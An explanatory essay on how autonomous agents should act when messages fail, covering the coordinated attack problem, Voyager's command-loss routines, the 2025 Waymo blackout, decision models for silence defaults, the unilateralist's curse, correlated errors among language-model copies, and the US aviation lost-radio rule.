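# Acting without confirmed agreement when autonomous agents lose communication

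## What goes wrong when agents cannot confirm a plan

Agents that share a task, whether they are people, vehicles or programs, usually coordinate by sending each other messages. These messages can stop because a radio breaks, a network splits, an opponent jams the signal, or the person who should answer is busy. Each agent must then act without knowing what the others have heard or will do. An agent's silence default is what it does when an expected message does not arrive. Engineers and commanders write some of these defaults years in advance, while others exist only because nobody considered what should happen.

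Suppose two rescue robots find a person trapped under a beam that is too heavy for either robot to lift alone. They must lift together to keep the beam level, because if only one lifts, the beam will tip and may crush the person. Robot A, at the north end, radios "lift at noon" to robot B, which is hidden behind rubble at the south end, and then the radio fails.

A cannot tell whether its message got through before the radio failed. If it did, B will lift at noon; otherwise, A will be lifting alone. Suppose the radio had lasted long enough for B to send an acknowledgement, a message confirming that A's had arrived. That would settle A's question only if it reached A, and B could not tell whether it had. A could then acknowledge the acknowledgement, which would reassure B if it arrived, but A would not know whether it had.

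### Why more messages do not settle it

Computer scientists call the difficulty of agreeing to act together over an unreliable link the coordinated attack problem. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) describe two divisions of an army, each led by a general, camped on separate hilltops. The divisions will win if they attack together, but either will lose if it attacks alone. The generals can communicate only by a messenger, who may get lost or be captured. Even when the messenger gets through every time, the generals cannot settle on an attack, because neither will move without being sure the other will too, and no finite exchange over a link that may lose messages can make both sides certain.

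Once the first message arrives, B knows the plan. After the acknowledgement, A knows that B knows it, and a third message would let B know that A knows that. ("Know" has a technical sense here: a machine knows a fact if the fact holds in every situation that would have left the machine with the same record of events.) But guaranteed joint action requires infinitely many such levels, which theorists call common knowledge, and each message adds at most one. The possibility of loss is enough to prevent common knowledge. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* points out that the generals lack it even when the messenger delivers every message.

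Sending ten copies of "lift at noon" is often enough, even though it doesn't guarantee that one arrives. If the radio loses each copy independently, the chance of losing all ten is tiny. But a snapped antenna or a jammer blocks all ten at once, and in the situations the puzzle represents, it is often hard to estimate how likely that is.

Halpern and Moses, drawing on earlier work about conversation, describe two sources of common knowledge besides messages: being present together at an event, and belonging to a community that shares a convention, as licensed drivers share the meaning of a red light. The counterpart for machines is information that someone puts into them before they join the system, and a silence default can be information of this kind. If both robots entered the building with the rule "if the radio fails, lift on the hour", each could count on the other having it even after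 the radio failed. However, someone would have had to write that rule before seeing the beam.

### Lone action and missed coordination

Two things can go wrong at noon. In lone action, one agent carries out its part of a joint plan while the others do not. In missed coordination, the agents should have acted together, but too few or none did. Comparing three possible rules under three possible message outcomes shows that adding an acknowledgement changes which error the robots risk but does not eliminate the risk.

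| Rule | Plan and acknowledgement both arrive | Plan gets lost | Plan arrives, acknowledgement gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lifts at noon regardless; B lifts if it received the plan | Both lift | A lifts alone | Both lift |
| A lifts only if it received the acknowledgement; B lifts if it received the plan | Both lift | Neither lifts | B lifts alone |
| Each lifts only if certain that the other will | Neither lifts | Neither lifts | Neither lifts |

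The bottom row rules out lone action, but it also rules out the rescue. *Common knowledge revisited* states the general result that any correct protocol for the coordinated attack problem guarantees that neither general ever attacks. A protocol is "correct" if the generals never attack except together, and the only way to meet that standard over an unreliable link is to stay in camp, even when messages get through.

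Doing nothing is also a default, and it can harm people. The person under the beam may be running out of air while two working robots stand by. A designer who writes no rule for lost radio contact has usually chosen this default without noticing. Whether it is the right choice depends on how much worse it is to tip the beam than to lift it late, and on how often messages are lost.

### What silence can mean

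The receiver faces a different uncertainty from the sender's. If B is waiting for A and hears nothing, A may have been crushed when the roof came down, or it may be working normally but slowly, transmitting into a jammed channel, or have nothing to report. These cases call for different responses, because a crushed partner will never lift, a slow one will lift in a minute, and a jammed one may be about to lift on the assumption that B heard the plan.

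Waiting does not by itself show why another agent is silent. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), studied groups of computer processes that have no synchronised clocks and no limit on how slowly a member may run, so a process cannot tell whether another has died or is only very slow. They proved that no protocol can guarantee that such a group reaches a decision if even one member may stop without warning. The proof assumes that every message is delivered correctly and exactly once, so even a perfect radio would not remove the ambiguity.

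Real systems work around this problem with clocks and time limits. *Distributed Computing From First Principles* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which each machine listens for a regular signal, called a heartbeat, from the others. If a heartbeat doesn't arrive within the time limit, the machine marks its partner as suspect, and after repeated misses it treats the partner as crashed. Early suspicions may be wrong, so some designs adjust the limit for each partner based on how promptly it has replied before. A time limit determines when the agent stops waiting, but doesn't reveal what happened at the other end. Shortening the limit reduces delay but causes more false alarms.

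Agents can also arrange in advance for silence to mean that all is well. For example, a third robot could act as lookout, with orders to radio at once if the roof shifts. *Silence* (Goren and Moses, 2018) analyzes what the others can learn when no message comes. If neither the lookout nor the link can fail, silence past the deadline means that the roof has not shifted, and no message is needed to confirm it. If the lookout can fail, silence means only that either the roof has not shifted or something has broken. *Null Messages, Information and Coordination* (2022) states that the listener can infer at most that the roof has not shifted if the lookout has not failed. Even this inference requires that the lookout would have radioed if the roof had shifted.

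Goren and Moses also show how the robots can still draw a firm conclusion from silence when a lookout might fail. If at most one lookout can fail, two are enough, because when both stay silent, at least one is working and has seen nothing. In general, if up to *f* members can fail, the silence of *f* + 1 is enough. Their model allows processes to crash but assumes that the links deliver every message on time. A jammer that silences both lookouts breaks that assumption, and the robots would take the silence as an all-clear.

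### Losing a supervisor and losing a peer

The problem depends on whether an agent has lost contact with a supervisor or a peer. A supervisor gives orders or permission, so an agent that loses contact with one may still be able to carry on, but it is unclear what it still has authority to do. A peer is someone whose action has to match the agent's own, so an agent that loses contact with one may do harm by acting, even with full authority. If the rescue robots lose their human operator but can still reach each other, they can lift the beam together, provided their standing orders allow it. If they lose contact with each other, permission to lift doesn't help them coordinate the lift.

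The two Voyager spacecraft, launched by NASA in 1977, are an unusually pure case of the first kind, because they have a supervisor on Earth and no peer that has to act in step. Ludwig and Taylor, in *Voyager Telecommunications*, describe a timer on board each craft that restarts whenever a valid command arrives. Controllers usually send a command every week to restart it, and Matsumoto (2016), in *Voyager Interstellar Mission*, gives the limit as six weeks. When the timer runs out, the software treats the craft's receiving equipment as failed and switches to spare parts one after another until a command gets through. After four unsuccessful passes, it stops switching parts and starts a stored programme that keeps collecting and transmitting scientific data until the craft stops working.

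The presumption of a fault on board can be wrong. Ludwig and Taylor note that a procedural error or a problem at a station on Earth can also trigger the routine, if it stops the weekly command from going out. The designers accepted that risk, presumably because a needless switch to spare hardware usually does little harm, whereas a craft that kept waiting on a dead receiver could never be controlled again. Automatic switching has both harmed and helped Voyager 2. In April 1978 a protective routine moved it from its main receiver to the spare, which turned out to have a failed component. Controllers ordered it back to the main receiver, which soon broke down, and for seven days the craft could receive no commands. The routine then switched it to the damaged spare again, and controllers have had to use special procedures to reach it through that receiver ever since. Matsumoto reports that neither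 Voyager had ever activated the stored programme by 2016, so it had not been tested in the same way.

### The main kinds of default

After its repairs fail, a Voyager spacecraft continues with a plan it already has. This is one of a few defaults that appear in very different systems, and all of them have everyday versions.

| Default | Everyday example | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Someone carrying one end of a sofa gets no answer to "ready?" and stands still | The person at the other end has already started down the stairs |
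| Continue the last plan | A babysitter who cannot reach the parents puts the child to bed at the agreed hour | The plan has changed and the news did not get through |
| Return to a known state | Hikers who lose each other walk back to the car park | One of them is hurt and needs the others to come |
| Hand authority over | The deputy runs the school while nobody can reach the head teacher | The head is still giving orders to someone else |
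| Act | A friend who has heard nothing from a lone sailor by nightfall calls the coastguard | The sailor is in harbour with a flat phone battery |

The sailor would want the friend to act on silence, even though doing so sounds reckless. A default can also change as the silence lasts. The friend rings twice before calling the coastguard, much as Voyager tries its spare parts before running its stored programme.

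Engineers also classify designs by what happens after a failure. In a fail-safe design, a fault or loss of contact leads to the less harmful state, usually inaction. In a fail-deadly design, loss of contact or command leads towards retaliation. The term comes from nuclear strategy, which aims to convince an enemy that destroying the government will not prevent a counterattack. When a system cannot complete the check that should approve an action, a fail-closed system refuses the action and a fail-open system allows it. For example, a shop's card reader that has lost its connection to the bank is fail-closed if it declines every payment, and fail-open if it accepts payments and settles them later.

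Whether failing "closed" or "open" causes harm depends on where the system is used. An electric lock that stays shut in a power cut protects a stockroom from thieves, but the same lock can kill people if it is on the only way out of a burning building.

### When stopping is safe

Whether stopping is safe also depends on the situation. An elevator that loses its control signal can clamp its brakes and hold its passengers safely between floors. An aircraft in flight can't stop safely. It comes down if its engines stop, and circling burns fuel, so its default has to be some form of flying on and landing. For the rescue robots, stopping becomes dangerous within a minute. Holding still just before noon only delays the rescue, but just after noon, when the beam is at waist height, a robot that freezes while its partner keeps lifting tips the beam onto the person they came to save.

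On a Saturday in December 2025, a substation fire in San Francisco cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its robotaxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car may occasionally request a confirmation check first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the spike in requests created a backlog. Some replies came late, and the delays added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) reports that some cars stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them, and that Waymo suspended service across the city until Sunday evening.

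Waymo blames the backlog rather than a broken link, so here a slow supervisor had much the same effect as an absent one. The company had introduced the checks early on, out of caution, and they had worked in smaller outages. One car hesitating at a dark junction is a nuisance, but the city-wide power cut made many cars hesitate at once, all waiting for answers from the same pool of supervisors.

According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, so clearing the jam could mean moving particular cars in a particular order. That is hard to arrange if the system treats every car as independent. Waymo is giving each car information about regional outages so that it can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. Fewer cars should then stand waiting for an answer, and more will rely on their own reading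 of the junction.

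## How to choose what silence should mean

Waymo is letting its cars cross junctions where the traffic lights are out without asking first, which changes what the cars do when they get no answer. Whether a change like this helps depends on how likely acting is to be right, how often messages get lost, what the agents gain by acting together, and what they lose when one acts alone.

To see how these quantities fit together, suppose that only one of the two rescue robots, A, can see whether the beam is free to move, and that the beam is free with probability *p*. If it is free, A radios the order to lift at noon, and the radio loses that message with probability *e*. Lifting together gains *G*. If only one robot lifts, the beam tips and the loss is *L*. If neither lifts, the score is zero. The robots share the gain and the loss as a team, so it makes no difference which of them lifted alone.

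*G* measures how much better things turn out than if both robots had stood still, and *L* measures how much worse. The more standing still would harm the trapped person, the larger *G* is and the smaller *L* is.

### Four policies

The robots could treat silence as an instruction to hold. B then lifts only if the order arrives, while A lifts whenever the beam is free, without waiting for a reply. When the beam is free, both robots lift if the order gets through, and A lifts alone if it doesn't. The average score is

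V1 = *p*[(1 − *e*)*G* − *eL*].

A more cautious A would lift only after receiving an acknowledgement, which passes the risk of lifting alone to B. The robots then face the same gamble as before, but only if the order arrives, so the score is

V2 = (1 − *e*)V1.

Silence could also mean go. B lifts at noon whether or not it hears anything, and A lifts if the beam is free. The order no longer affects what either robot does, so *e* drops out, but B lifts alone every time the beam is stuck:

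V3 = *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

Under the fourth policy, the robots never lift, which always scores zero. The table compares the four policies when the radio loses one message in ten and a joint lift scores 1.

| Policy | *p* = 0.5, *L* = 5 | *p* = 0.5, *L* = 20 | *p* = 0.95, *L* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence means hold; A does not wait for a reply (V1) | 0.20 | −0.55 | 0.38 |
| Silence means hold; A waits for an acknowledgement (V2) | 0.18 | −0.50 | 0.34 |
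| Silence means go (V3) | −2.00 | −9.50 | 0.70 |
| Never act | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting for the acknowledgement is never the best policy in this model. If V1 is positive, the robots do better without the wait, and if V1 is negative, they do better by never lifting. A can still repeat the order until it receives an acknowledgement, as long as it lifts at noon whether or not one has arrived. Repeating the order makes B more likely to hear it, without making A less likely to lift.

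Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, compared the first three of these policies for the two generals. They found that when messages rarely get lost, the generals do best if the first attacks without waiting for a reply and the second attacks on receiving one message. The generals can attack because they want only a good average result, so they accept a small chance that one of them attacks alone.

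### When silence should mean go

Letting silence mean go does better than holding when V3 exceeds V1, which simplifies to

*pe*(*G* + *L*) > (1 − *p*)*L*.

The left side is the expected harm from holding. With probability *pe*, A sends an order that gets lost, and B turns a gain of *G* into a loss of *L* by standing still. The right side is the expected harm from going. With probability 1 − *p*, the beam is stuck and A stands still, so B tips the beam if it goes. Morris and Shin give the same threshold in a footnote.

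With *p* at 0.5 and *L* at 5, the left side is 0.3 and the right side is 2.5, so B should hold. With *p* at 0.95, the left side is 0.57 and the right side is 0.25, so B should go. B should switch from holding to going when *p* is about 0.89. The inequality only compares going with holding. A designer also has to check that V3 is above zero, because otherwise the robots should never lift.

A choir that meets every Tuesday uses silence to mean go. Members come unless they hear that practice is off, because it nearly always takes place. The choir also sends a message when the plan is off, which the robots in the table do not do. If A radioed "don't lift" whenever the beam was stuck, B would lift alone only when that warning got lost. The score would be *pG* − (1 − *p*)*eL*, or about 0.93 instead of 0.70 when *p* is 0.95. When one case is much more common than the other, it is usually better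 to let silence stand for the common case and use the unreliable link for the exception.

In nuclear retaliation, silence may mean "go" for a different reason. An attack could destroy the people who would send the order, so *e* is highest exactly when the order would be right.

### Sending the order more than once

Raising the loss *L* from 5 to 20 lowers V1 from 0.20 to −0.55. Holding on silence is now worth more than never acting only if *e* is below *G*/(*G* + *L*), or about 4.8%, so the radio is too unreliable at 10%.

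Repetition helps if the radio loses each copy independently. If A sends three copies, the chance of losing all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand, and V1 rises to about 0.49, close to the 0.5 that a perfect radio would give.

Now suppose the 10% loss rate has two causes. There is a 5% chance that someone is jamming the channel, which blocks every copy, and the remaining losses are random. One copy still fails 10% of the time, so tests with single messages would give the same results as before. But three copies now all fail about 5% of the time rather than 0.1%, and V1 is −0.03. Even a hundred copies would not bring V1 above zero, because the chance of jamming alone is higher than the 4.8% the robots can tolerate. A should next work on adding a second channel that the same jammer cannot reach, such as a cable, a lamp or a knock on the beam.

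### What B can infer from silence

When B hears nothing by noon, either the beam was stuck and A sent no order, or A sent one and it got lost. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts the chance of a lost order at

*pe* / (*pe* + 1 − *p*).

If *p* was 50% beforehand, this comes to 9%. Because the radio usually works, silence is strong evidence that there was nothing to send. If *p* was 95%, silence lowers it only to 66%.

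With *L* at 5, B does better by lifting whenever the chance that A sent an order is above 45%. The threshold is this low because A may be about to lift alone, which makes standing still risky too. Without that risk, the threshold would be 83%.

The same rule gives the probability that a silent partner has crashed. Suppose there is a 1% chance that A has crashed, and that the link randomly loses one in ten of A's regular heartbeat signals. After one missed heartbeat, the chance of a crash is about 9%. After two it is 50%, and after three it is 91%. It would then be reasonable to treat A as dead after three missed heartbeats.

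If there is also a 1% chance of jamming, the chance of a crash after three missed heartbeats is only 48%. With further silence, the estimate levels off near 50%, because a crashed partner and a jammed one are equally silent while the jamming lasts. To be more certain, B needs a different kind of evidence, such as whether it can still hear anyone else on the same channel.

### Agents that count only their own losses

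So far the robots have shared every loss. In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein described what is now called the electronic mail game, in which each player counts only their own losses. *Efficient Communication in the Electronic Mail Game* (De Jaegher, 2007) retells it as a story about a date. Rowena learns that a good film is showing and emails Colin to invite him. If they go together, each gains 1. Whoever goes alone loses 5, and whoever stays at home loses nothing. Their computers automatically acknowledge every message, including acknowledgements, until one gets lost.

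If Colin receives no message, he should stay at home, because there is probably no good film. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* starts from almost the same numbers, with a 51% chance that there was nothing to report. If one message in ten gets lost, receiving none raises that chance to 91%.

Now suppose that Rowena has sent the invitation and received no reply. Her message may have got lost, which has probability *e*. Or it may have arrived and Colin's reply got lost, which has probability (1 − *e*)*e*. The chance that her own message was the one that failed is therefore

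*e* / [*e* + (1 − *e*)*e*] = 1/(2 − *e*).

When *e* is 10%, this is 53%, and it stays above half however reliable the email is. If her invitation failed, Colin is at home. If she goes, her expected payoff is at most 0.47 × 1 − 0.53 × 5, or about −2.2, so she stays at home too.

If Colin received the invitation and replied but heard nothing further, he can work out that there is a 53% chance that his reply was lost and Rowena is staying at home because she didn't receive it. So he stays at home too. The same reasoning applies after four messages or forty. When the harm from going alone is greater than the benefit of going together, neither of them ever goes, even after many messages have arrived.

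The result changes if Rowena cares about Colin's wasted evening as much as her own. Suppose they have agreed that Colin will go if he gets the invitation. When no reply comes, going still has an expected value of about −2.2, but staying at home is now worth about −2.4, because there is a 47% chance that Colin is on his way to the cinema. So she should go, even though she will more likely than not be there alone. In general, going is better when (1 − *e*)*G* is greater than *eL*, which is also the condition for V1 to be positive.

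Morris and Shin distinguish agents that pursue their own interests from agents that others can rely on to follow the rules they were given. They expect coordination to be easier for computer processors than for people in a market. Two robots with the same owner are like the processors, because the owner can install the rule in both and count the total damage. Two robots from rival companies that are each liable only for their own accidents are closer to self-interested agents like Rowena and Colin.

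### How to stop asking for replies

Rowena's difficulty also depends on the automatic replies, so adding an acknowledgement can break a plan that works without one. Without the replies, she would know only that one invitation in ten gets lost. Going would be worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5, or 0.4, even if she cared only about her own evening. When a reply is due and doesn't come, her estimate of the chance that the invitation was lost rises from 10% to 53%.

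In *Coordinated action in the Electronic Mail Game*, Binmore and Samuelson (2001) let the players choose whether to communicate, but communicating lowers their payoffs. The game then has several equilibria, meaning sets of strategies from which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. These include one in which the players ignore messages and another in which one player sends a single message and they coordinate whenever it arrives. De Jaegher adds that expectations can keep the players in a worse equilibrium, in which Rowena demands a long chain of confirmations because she believes that Colin does.

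De Jaegher then drops the assumption that every reply proves that the previous message arrived. People often say "OK" without having heard the question. If Colin can send an "OK" that Rowena wasn't expecting, she has good reason to read it as an attempt to save their evening out, since he would not bother to send it if he meant to stay at home. Once the players read unexpected messages this way, equilibria with long chains of confirmations no longer pass the usual stability tests, and only those with at most one confirmation remain.

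Contract law has a similar convention. Under the postal acceptance rule, which de Jaegher mentions, a person who accepts an offer by letter is bound as soon as the letter is posted. Neither side needs to confirm that it arrived. The rule settles in advance who bears the risk if the letter is lost.

Other theorists disagree about how far the paralysis reaches. Morris (2000), in *Faulty Communication*, finds that it persists with more realistic timing and more than two players, and that it may persist even when players choose whether to communicate. Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, argues that the model gives the wrong answer about what is rational because it assumes that the agents have common knowledge of their own rationality. The reasoning works only if Rowena is sure that Colin will follow every step of it, and that he is sure of the same about her. If she thinks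 he may turn up without following it, the reasoning can fail.

Binmore and Samuelson's theory predicts that players of the e-mail game will pay more attention to messages when sending them is voluntary or costly. Kawagoe and Takizawa (2012) had people play several versions of the game in *An experimental study of e-mail games with strategic information transmission and communication cost*. They found little evidence for the prediction, and some results contradicted it. A designer who wants people to act on one message should probably tell them so beforehand, rather than hope they will arrive at that rule themselves.

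### Many agents, each able to act alone

With more than two agents, the chance that at least one acts alone can grow quickly. Suppose a river authority runs 100 flood gates, and opening any one of them would flood a town. Each gate's controller may open it without permission if it loses contact with the control room and judges the water to be dangerously high. If all 100 controllers lose contact and each has an independent 1% chance of wrongly judging the water to be dangerously high, the chance that at least one gate opens is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

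Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. Their agents all want what is best for everyone, and their estimates of how much good the action would do contain random errors but no bias towards acting. But the agent with the most optimistic estimate decides for the whole group, and the larger the group, the further that estimate tends to be above the truth. In one example, the action's harm is as large as a typical error, and with only four agents the chance that somebody takes it is about half.

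When a plan needs every agent to act, the danger is instead that one of them won't. If the authority must open all 100 gates together to relieve a dam, and each has a 1% chance of staying shut, there is a 63% chance that at least one stays shut and the operation fails. Rules that make each controller more cautious reduce the risk that one wrongly acts alone, but increase the risk that one fails to act when all must. Before choosing a silence default for a large group, a designer has to know whether a single agent can carry out the action or can prevent it.

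Bostrom and colleagues describe several remedies, some of which work without communication. In one, each agent asks what it should conclude if it turned out to be the only one in favour, and demands stronger evidence before acting. Their model assumes the action is as likely to be good as bad, so a lone agent should act whenever its estimate of the action's value is above zero. The best cut-off rises to 0.54 with two agents and 1 with four, measured in units of the typical error in an estimate. To apply this, the agents need to know roughly how many others could act.

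Alternatively, the group can name one decider in advance. Bostrom and colleagues use the rule that only the tallest member may act, and in their five-agent calculations this works nearly as well as the more complicated cut-off. For the flood gates, only the lowest-numbered controller might be allowed to open a gate on its own judgment. But the others cannot tell over a dead link whether that controller is still working. If it has crashed and none of them takes over, no controller acts. If the next one takes over while the first is still working, there are two deciders.

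Bostrom and colleagues also raise an objection to their own advice. Much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who acted despite their contemporaries' disapproval, and a rule against lone action would have stopped some of them. They reply that successful rebels may be easier to remember than failed ones, and that older societies may have been so deferential that a push towards lone action did some good.

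In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument but points out that institutions often already limit the damage. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch such problems. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, where these safeguards are missing. An agent that has lost contact is in a similar position, because the supervisor who would normally catch its error is often the one it can't reach.

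### Copies that make the same mistake

The 63% figure assumes that the controllers err independently. If all 100 run the same software and read the same sensor, so they always err together, the chance that any gate opens wrongly falls to 1%, but all 100 then open at once. The average number of wrongly opened gates is one in both cases. Identical controllers are much safer if a single open gate is enough to flood the town, but they may be far more dangerous if 100 open gates would wash away the valley.

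Identical agents also make poor checks on each other. Suppose a gate may open only if two controllers agree, and each controller is wrong 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 0.01% of the time, so the second controller removes 99% of the risk. If their errors match perfectly, both are wrong 1% of the time and the second controller adds nothing. If the correlation between their errors is 0.7, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, both are wrong about 0.7% of the time, so the second controller removes less than a third of the risk.

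A correlation of 0.7 is realistic for some current software. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) simulated a betting market whose traders were copies of one large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. Each question had one true and one false answer. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten copies carried about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters. Using 40 copies made almost no difference. The market of ten chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy.

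Some of the overlap came from training models to prefer answers that people rate highly. In one family of models, this stage of training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. To reduce the overlap, Begin and colleagues gave the copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, which lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. Pairs of different models had a correlation of about 0.40. Most of the models were small, and the questions were about popular misconceptions, which may have produced more shared errors than other questions would.

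Buying controllers from different companies does not ensure independence either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when their companies and designs differed. If that continues, replacing each controller with a better one could make the group less diverse.

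*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 questions. These figures probably overstate the problem. The study measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, so a surprising outcome pushes every model's error in the same direction, even if the models reached their forecasts separately. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any claim of excessive agreement depends on how one expects independent models to behave. If some questions are harder than others, models will fail on the same ones even if they haven't copied each other.

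When choosing a silence default, whether the controllers fail together matters more than why. If every controller misjudges the same rare kind of storm, all the gates open, whether the cause is shared training or a storm that is hard to judge. The cause does affect the remedy. Mixing suppliers may help if the problem is shared training, but if all the controllers misjudge the storm because it is difficult, the only remedy is to give some of them different evidence.

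Identical software can help when the aim is to act together. Two identical robots that detect the same radio failure at the same moment will choose the same default, so neither lifts alone. They diverge only when their inputs differ, for example when only one received the last message, so identical software does not remove *e* from the calculation.

### Waiting for contact to return

The four policies all require a decision at noon. Often an agent can also wait, and the link may come back. Suppose the robots have a standing rule to lift at noon on silence, the radio is known to be dead, and there is a 95% chance that the beam is free. They could instead set the lift for ten minutes later. Let *w* be the chance that contact returns in time for B to learn whether the beam is free, and let *d* be the share of the gain that the delay destroys. Waiting is better when

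*w*(1 − *p*)*L* > *dpG*.

The left side is the chance that news arrives, multiplied by the loss it could prevent. The right side is what a good plan loses through the delay. When *L* is 5 and the radio has an even chance of recovering, the robots should wait if the delay would reduce the gain by less than about 13%. When *L* is 10, this threshold rises to about 26%.

Irreversible actions have a large *L*. If B can lower the beam again before it does harm, its loss from lifting alone is only the effort of putting things back. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a dozen or two European rabbits brought from England to Australia in 1859, expecting little harm. The rabbits spread over large areas of farmland, and nobody could reverse the introduction. Even reversible actions can lead to large losses if agents disagree, because one may keep undoing what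 another has done.

Agents can often divide a plan into a part they can undo and a part they can't. While B waits, it should put off only the lift. It can still move to its end of the beam and take a grip, so that it can carry out a later order faster.

Waiting is useful only if something may change. If the antenna has snapped and nobody is coming to mend it, *w* is zero and the delay only does harm. The longer a silence lasts, the more likely it is that the cause is permanent, while the person under the beam keeps getting weaker. This is a reason to write a default in stages, with the robots holding at first and then acting after a set time. They must share the same timetable, or one will reach the second stage early and lift alone.

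### When nobody knows the numbers

One objection is that designers rarely know *p* or *L*. They may have good records of how often a radio fails, but not of how often a rare order turns out to be right, or of how much damage a lone action would do when nobody has yet taken one.

A designer can make some of these choices without estimating every quantity. Whether to act on a received order or never act at all depends on *e*, *G* and *L*, but not on *p*. Whether silence should mean go depends strongly on *p* and less on *L*. With one message in ten lost, silence should mean go only if *p* exceeds 83% when the loss from acting alone equals the gain from acting together, 89% when the loss is five times the gain, and 95% when it is twenty times the gain. A designer who thinks *p* is around 60% can therefore reject go without estimating *L*.

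Rare disasters are harder to handle. Suppose a lone lift usually causes a loss of 5 but has a 1% chance of bringing down the building, a loss of 1,000. The average loss is then about 15 rather than 5, and V1 falls from 0.20 to −0.30. The best policy changes from acting on orders to never acting because of an event that might not occur in fifty trials. Armstrong notes that people's estimates vary widely because there is so little data about such disasters, which makes it more likely that someone will act on an optimistic estimate.

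Engineers often avoid averages for this reason. Morris and Shin observe that computer scientists who design protocols usually want a guarantee about the worst case instead of the best expected score. If *p* is unknown but the radio is known to be reliable enough, a worst-case guarantee favours holding on silence, because V1 is then never below zero whatever *p* is, while V3 could be as low as −*L*. But the designer still has to assume some limit on how bad the radio can be. Without one, the only policy that never scores below zero is to do nothing, which leaves the robots standing beside the beam.

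That limit is hardest to set when an opponent can jam the link. The calculation treats *e* as a fixed property of the radio, but a jammer can choose when to raise it. If silence means hold, an opponent can stop the operation by jamming the order. If silence means go and B relies on A to cancel the lift, the opponent can jam the cancellation and make B lift alone.

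## Aircraft that lose radio contact

A pilot flying through cloud cannot see other aircraft and relies on an air traffic controller to keep the planes apart. The controller radios each pilot a clearance, which is permission to fly a particular route at a particular altitude. If the radio fails, the pilot cannot stop and wait for it to come back, and a wrong guess about what the controller expects could cause a collision. The law therefore sets a default for what pilots do when they lose contact. The current US rule, section 91.185 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, dates from 1989.

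### The rule for pilots

The rule covers flights under instrument flight rules, the procedures that let pilots fly without seeing where they are going. The eCFR's *IFR operations* requires the pilot to continue by sight and land as soon as practicable if the weather is clear enough, or later becomes so. The controller may not know which airport the pilot will choose, but a pilot who can see other aircraft has less need of a controller to avoid them.

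In cloud, the pilot has to work out a route, an altitude and a time. The route is normally the one in the last clearance received. If the controller was steering the aircraft with headings, known as radar vectors, the pilot flies straight to the point or airway the controller said they were leading to. Without an assigned route, the pilot takes the one the controller said to expect or, if there was none, the one in the flight plan filed before departure.

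The pilot flies at the highest of three altitudes: the last one assigned, the minimum for instrument flight, and the one the controller said to expect. The pilot determines this altitude separately for each segment of the route, so the aircraft may climb to cross a mountain and descend afterwards.

A clearance may stop short of the destination, at a point called the clearance limit. The controller usually gives a time at which to expect a further clearance. If the approach to the runway begins at the limit, a pilot who has lost radio contact starts down at that time, or at the estimated arrival time if the controller gave none. If the approach begins elsewhere, the pilot leaves the limit at the stated time, or on reaching it if there is none, then flies to a point where an approach begins and starts down as close as possible to the estimated arrival time.

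### One flight from failure to approach

Suppose a light aircraft takes off at 14:00 into cloud that covers the whole region. Its flight plan is for a 90-minute journey over three points called Birch, Cedar and Dale, with the approach beginning at Dale. The controller has cleared the aircraft only as far as Cedar, at 7,000 feet, and has told the pilot to expect 9,000 feet after Birch and a further clearance at 15:10. At 14:20 the controller turns the aircraft off its route to avoid slower traffic, on a heading that will take it back to Birch, and then the radio fails.

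| Time | What the pilot does | How the controller can predict it |
|---|---|---|
| 14:20 | Flies straight to Birch at 7,000 feet | The controller named Birch when giving the heading |
| 14:30 | Passes Birch, follows the assigned route towards Cedar and climbs to 11,000 feet | Both have charts showing 11,000 feet as the minimum over the hills ahead |
| 15:00 | Reaches Cedar and circles | The clearance ends there |
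| 15:10 | Leaves Cedar for Dale and descends to 9,000 feet | The controller gave the time; the flight plan gives the route; 9,000 feet is now the highest of the three altitudes |
| 15:22 | Reaches Dale and circles | It is too early to start the approach |
| 15:30 | Begins the approach | Takeoff time plus the 90 minutes in the flight plan |

The controller can therefore move other aircraft out of the way before the silent one arrives. But the pilot may find a gap in the cloud and land somewhere else, and if the airport has several approaches, the rule does not determine which one the pilot will use.

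### Why the rule works without contact

*Two-way Radio Communications Failure*, guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US aviation, states that controllers will assume the pilot is following section 91.185. Pilots read the same guidance, so they know what controllers will assume. Halpern and Moses compared this kind of shared convention to a red light. Almost everything the pilot and controller need to apply the rule is in a document they both have, in something they both heard, or on a clock.

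The pilot and controller also have an easier problem than the two generals, because only the pilot needs to be predictable. The controller can still talk to everyone else in the area. If the silent aircraft follows a known path, the controller can route other traffic around it without the pilot needing to know how.

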